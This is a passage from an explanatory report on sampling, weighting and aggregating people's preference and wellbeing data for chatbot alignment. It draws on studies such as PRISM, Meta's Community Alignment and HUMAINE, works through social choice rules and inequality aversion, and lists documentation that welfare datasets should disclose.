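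Holtdirk and colleagues also found that the models' accuracy in guessing individual answers poorly predicted whether the completed data gave correct results. A model that always picks the most likely answer can be accurate and still remove unusual people from the data. In wellbeing data, these would include many of the most dissatisfied people.

Training on survey results may improve predictions. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned models on country-level results from global surveys. This brought predicted answers closer to real ones, even for countries left out of the training. The real answers still came from surveys, so any selection bias or differences in how respondents used the scale would carry over to the predictions.

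The evidence doesn't yet support using a model's predictions to stand in for people who haven't been surveyed. The models in the 64-country study were least accurate in the kinds of places where surveys are scarce, and newer models haven't been shown to do better there. A developer who wants to try could first withhold a surveyed country's results from the model, then check whether it predicts that country's average more accurately than the neighbouring countries' averages do. Pataranutaporn and colleagues see a more modest use for models in flagging odd changes between survey waves, which researchers would then check against the original data.

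## Choosing whom to sample and how to weigh their answers

If a model can't stand in for people nobody has asked, a developer who wants to represent everyone has to decide whom to ask and how much each answer should count. The best-documented attempts come from projects that recruit people to judge chatbot responses. Participants rate text rather than their own lives, but the recruiters face the same problems as someone collecting data on welfare.

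### Who judges chatbots

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) was an early attempt at wide coverage. In late 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses. The British and American samples roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. In other countries, the researchers ran 33 national studies, with quotas to give each world region a similar number of people. Everyone had to speak English, and the sample is disproportionately White, Western and educated.

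Groups ranked the models differently. Compared with the overall ranking, one model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia, and another ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Chance explains some of this, since rankings based on only 100 people varied a lot.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Groups of 10 or 20 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that the population rated lower. Letting 100 White Americans choose, rather than a representative group of 100, slightly raised the average rating across the US sample but left non-White participants worse off.

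*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment project, which began with a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov matched each national sample to the population on traits including age, gender, education and region. Participants chose between responses that expressed different values, such as traditional and secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country but differed little between countries.

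The dataset that Meta released for training contains 233,319 comparisons made by a separate group of 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. A vendor tried to match the annotators to each country's generative AI users, not to its whole population, but often failed. In India, 69% of annotators were men and only 4% were 55 or older. Older annotators struggled with the software, and some needed help by video call. All instructions were in English. To correct the demographic imbalances, the researchers selected subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance education. Even in the Indian subset, 74% had completed post-secondary education.

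Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited a larger sample from only two countries for HUMAINE, a ranking of chatbots. Participants' preferences differed most by age. A model's rank shifted by an average of 2.8 places between age groups, compared with 1.5 between political groups and 1.3 between ethnic groups.

| Data | People | Countries | Matching to the population |
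|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 (by birth) | Age, gender and ethnicity, in the UK and US only |
| YouGov survey for Meta | 15,000 | 5 | Age, gender, education and region, plus race in the US |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 5 | Age, gender and ethnicity, in subsets totalling 2,215 people |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 | 2 | Quotas and census weights for age, ethnicity and politics |

A dataset can also leave people out by limiting the options they can choose from. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model generated four responses to a prompt, only 15% of the sets, on average, included one that expressed traditional values. Asking for four responses with diverse values raised the share to 60%. Similarly, a welfare follow-up with questions only about satisfaction can't record a loss of family harmony.

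### Weighting the judges

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried to make the PRISM data more representative of American adults. They used a lottery like those that select citizens' assemblies to draw 145 of the 1,394 PRISM raters, with quotas on seven traits, including religion and education. They trained one model on this panel's judgements alone and another on everyone's judgements, weighting each rater by their chance of being drawn. An AI judge compared the models' answers against 75 rules that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. The panel's model beat a model trained on unweighted data 62% of the time, and the weighted model did so 52% of the time.

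Better representation may not explain the larger gain. The weights reproduce, on average, what a model would learn from all the panels in the lottery, so representation alone should have helped both models about equally. The researchers trained on only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, yet the model trained on it also beat one trained on PRISM's American sample. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values.

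Even with perfect weights, if 51% of people prefer one response and 49% another, a chatbot trained only to maximize the reward will always give the first. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose population-proportional alignment, in which the chance of giving a response roughly follows the share of people who like it best.

Developers can't always work out those shares, because annotators usually compare two responses at a time. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses in the order A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. People then split 50–50 on every pair, and nobody ranks B first. If half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, people again split 50–50 on every pair, but half rank B first. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate the range of shares that fit the data and design the chatbot's behaviour around that range.

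Proportionality can also reduce the number of people who get the right advice when advice helps some people and harms others. If one piece of advice suits 60% of users, another suits the remaining 40%, and the chatbot can't tell the users apart, always giving the first suits 60%. Giving each in proportion suits only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, though no group is then certain to get the wrong advice.

Choosing a panel and weighting its answers cannot remove a bias that all the judges share. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove that votes can show how much more one annotator favours long answers than another, but not how much they all do. Someone therefore has to choose a baseline, which Ferrara and colleagues call a normative decision. Similarly, if flattery raised reported satisfaction in every group, no set of weights would correct the error.

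### What representing everyone could mean

Standard reward models already combine people's judgements by a particular rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with enough data, these models rank responses by how often a random person prefers them to a random alternative, which voting theorists call the Borda count. This rule favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, but it doesn't account for how much is at stake for each person. Welfare estimates include the size of gains and losses, so a developer can use other rules.

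These rules can lead to different actions from the same data. In an invented example with three countries, everyone in P now has a welfare of 7, everyone in Q has 6 and everyone in R has 5. P has 80% of a chatbot's users, Q has 15% and R has 5%.

| Policy | Change in P | Change in Q | Change in R | Average over people | Average over countries | Lowest country afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
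| 1 | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | **+0.34** | −0.03 | 4.7 |
| 2 | +0.1 | +0.9 | 0 | +0.22 | **+0.33** | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.05 | +0.23 | **5.6** |

Policy 1 is best if people count equally, policy 2 if countries count equally, and policy 3 if the aim is to protect the worst-off country. With separate targets, each country gets the policy that is best for it, but this is possible only if the chatbot can behave differently in each country.

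Counting countries equally gives one person in R as much weight as 16 people in P. That is hard to justify if welfare is what matters, though it stops a large country from always deciding for small ones. Developers may also end up weighting neither countries nor people equally. About a third of Community Alignment's annotators live in India, which has about two-thirds of the five countries' combined population. If a developer pools the data without weights, each country's influence depends on how many annotators the vendor could find there.

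The rules also need different kinds of comparison between people. For both averages, a one-point change must represent the same change in welfare in every country, but the levels don't have to be comparable. If people in Q report only half of each change, policy 2 actually raises their welfare by 1.8 points. Counting people equally should then select policy 2 (+0.35) over policy 1 (+0.30).

Protecting the worst-off country requires welfare levels that are comparable between countries. If people in R report 1.5 points less than equally well-off people elsewhere, their true level is 6.5. Q is then the worst-off country, and the lowest country's welfare is highest under policy 2. Separate targets require no comparison between countries, but welfare still has to be comparable between people in the same country.

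*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) proves that when changes in welfare can be compared between people but levels cannot, any rule that meets a few standard conditions must add up everyone's welfare. If no comparisons between people are possible, no rule can meet those conditions. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) summarizes Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which concerns rules that use only each person's ranking of three or more options. No such rule can respect unanimous preferences and judge each pair of options on its own without making one person a dictator.

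In the 65-nation study of life satisfaction, loadings were much closer to equal across nations than intercepts. The data therefore support averaging changes better than identifying the worst-off country. Without comparing levels, a developer could still protect people by rejecting any policy that makes a group worse off. This rule would exclude policy 1 and requires only that researchers can tell whether each group gained or lost.

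### How much inequality people accept

In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people in the United Kingdom to trade average satisfaction against equality. Participants rated five described lives from 0 to 10, either before or after making two kinds of choice between such lives. In the medical choices, they could accept a certain outcome or risk a worse one for the chance of a better one. In the policy choices, they decided for a whole society, themselves included, between a policy that gave everyone the same life and one that made some people better off and others worse off.

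Excluding choices that involved death, 79% of participants were averse to risk for themselves and 87% were averse to inequality in society. The median participant weighted a loss in society about four times as heavily as an equal gain. These attitudes had no clear relation to political views.

The researchers then calculated the level of satisfaction that, if everyone had it, participants would consider as good as the actual British distribution. The actual mean was 7.45, while the equivalent level based on the policy choices was 6.53 using the mean of participants' valuations and 5.69 using the median. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the mean is an inadequate summary of a population's satisfaction. The size of the gap is uncertain because people tend to give tiny risks too much weight. Across the medical and policy choices, the gaps ranged from 0.46 to 1.76 points, and a standard correction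 for this tendency reduced them to between 0.30 and 0.74.

Someone who won't let one person fall from 4 to 2 so that another can rise from 4 to 6 may object to inequality, or may think that the fall reduces welfare by more than the rise increases it. In the second case, adding up welfare is still right, but equal steps in the raw scores don't represent equal changes in welfare. The mean score is a poor summary either way. But unequal steps on the scale can't easily explain why 73% of participants were more cautious for society than for themselves.

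All participants came from Prolific, with quotas for age, sex and party, but not for income, education, ethnicity or health. Nearly half (141) supported Labour, although the party won about a third of the vote in the 2024 election. About one in six didn't complete all the choices, and some of them said they were uncomfortable deciding for others or about death. The results therefore describe British people who take paid online surveys and are willing to make such trade-offs. They are good evidence that many people reject simple averages, but they can't establish how much weight the worst-off should get worldwide.

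These participants would probably want a developer to protect people with very low satisfaction. To do this, the developer would have to compare levels of satisfaction, which is the kind of comparison that international data support least. The developer could partly avoid this problem by using evidence such as poverty or illness, along with scores, to identify who is worst off.

### Separate targets and small groups

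Separate targets can respect cultural differences in how happy people want to be, but nationality may be a poor way to divide users because the preferences Zhang and colleagues measured varied mostly within countries. Assuming that members of a group want the same things would also lead to stereotyping. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), background traits explained about 19% of the variation in real people's survey answers, but about 70% of the variation in language models' answers when they responded as those people. A chatbot that relied too heavily on background traits might prioritize family harmony for a Japanese user who wants to move away from a controlling family.

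Narrower groups represent their members better but provide fewer answers. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used part of the HUMAINE data, with 14,266 votes from the largest ethnic group and 1,392 from the smallest. The smallest group's margin of error is more than three times as wide as the largest group's.

Petrova and colleagues pulled each group's estimate towards the overall average, much as Raj did for individual raters. This reduces the typical error but can hide harm to an unusual group. Suppose 25 users in a small group report an average loss of 0.5 points, while users overall report an average gain of 0.2. If the standard deviation is 2 for individual changes and 0.3 for the groups' true averages, the adjusted estimate for the small group is a loss of only 0.05 points. If the group had 400 users and the same reported loss, the adjusted estimate would be a loss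 of 0.43.

Developers can deliberately recruit more people from small groups, then give each of them less weight when estimating the overall average. This is expensive, because a randomised trial with the same variation would need about 700 people from each group in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.3 points. A rule against harming any group therefore does little to protect groups that are too small to study.

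### People who decline to be measured

Among the American annotators in Community Alignment, 18% preferred not to state their ethnicity. Sana and colleagues set no quota for people who gave that answer, so their lottery could include many of them or none.

People may have good reasons to refuse. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that privacy risks remain even after they replaced names with codes, and that the people who provide feedback don't usually share in the profits. Someone may also not want a provider to know how satisfied they are. If the provider estimates that person's welfare from similar users, its average may become more accurate, but it is still drawing the kind of conclusion the person didn't want drawn.

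A less intrusive option is to leave these people's welfare unknown and report a range. Suppose 15% of users refuse, and a policy raises welfare by an average of 0.2 points among the rest. If its average effect on those who refuse lies between −1 and +1, the overall effect lies between +0.02 and +0.32. The policy raises average welfare even in the worst case, though it may harm the people who refused. Community organisations could raise objections on their behalf without handing over anyone's data.

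### What the documentation has to disclose

The word "representative" tells a reader little unless the documentation names the population and the traits on which the sample matches it. Zhang and colleagues call their subsets "balanced" instead, and publish tables of each country's annotators by age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics. To check a welfare dataset's claim to represent everyone, outsiders would need to know:

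- **The population and the rule.** The developer should state whether the target covers current users, all adults or everyone affected, and how it combines their welfare. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review by statisticians, deciding what to estimate is the central challenge when annotators differ.
- **Losses at each stage.** For each country and group, this means how many people the researchers invited, how many agreed, answered and stopped, and how many the researchers removed. Meta's team removed more than 350 annotators for poor quality, and such checks can also change who remains.
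- **The weights.** Readers need the traits used, the source of the population figures, the largest weights and the treatment of people who withheld information.
- **The questions and scales.** These include every translation, the labels on the scale and whether people answered to an interviewer or on a screen. PRISM's raters moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing a number, and Kirk and colleagues warn that such ratings are less comparable between people than rankings are.
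- **Evidence of comparability.** The developer should report tests of loadings and intercepts, any calibration questions, and which group's scale it treated as the standard.
- **Results by group.** Each estimate needs a margin of error, and the developer should name the groups that were too small to assess.

Full disclosure can conflict with privacy, because a table that combines age, religion and region may identify a person who is the only one in their group. Developers could publish broader categories and let independent auditors check the detailed records.
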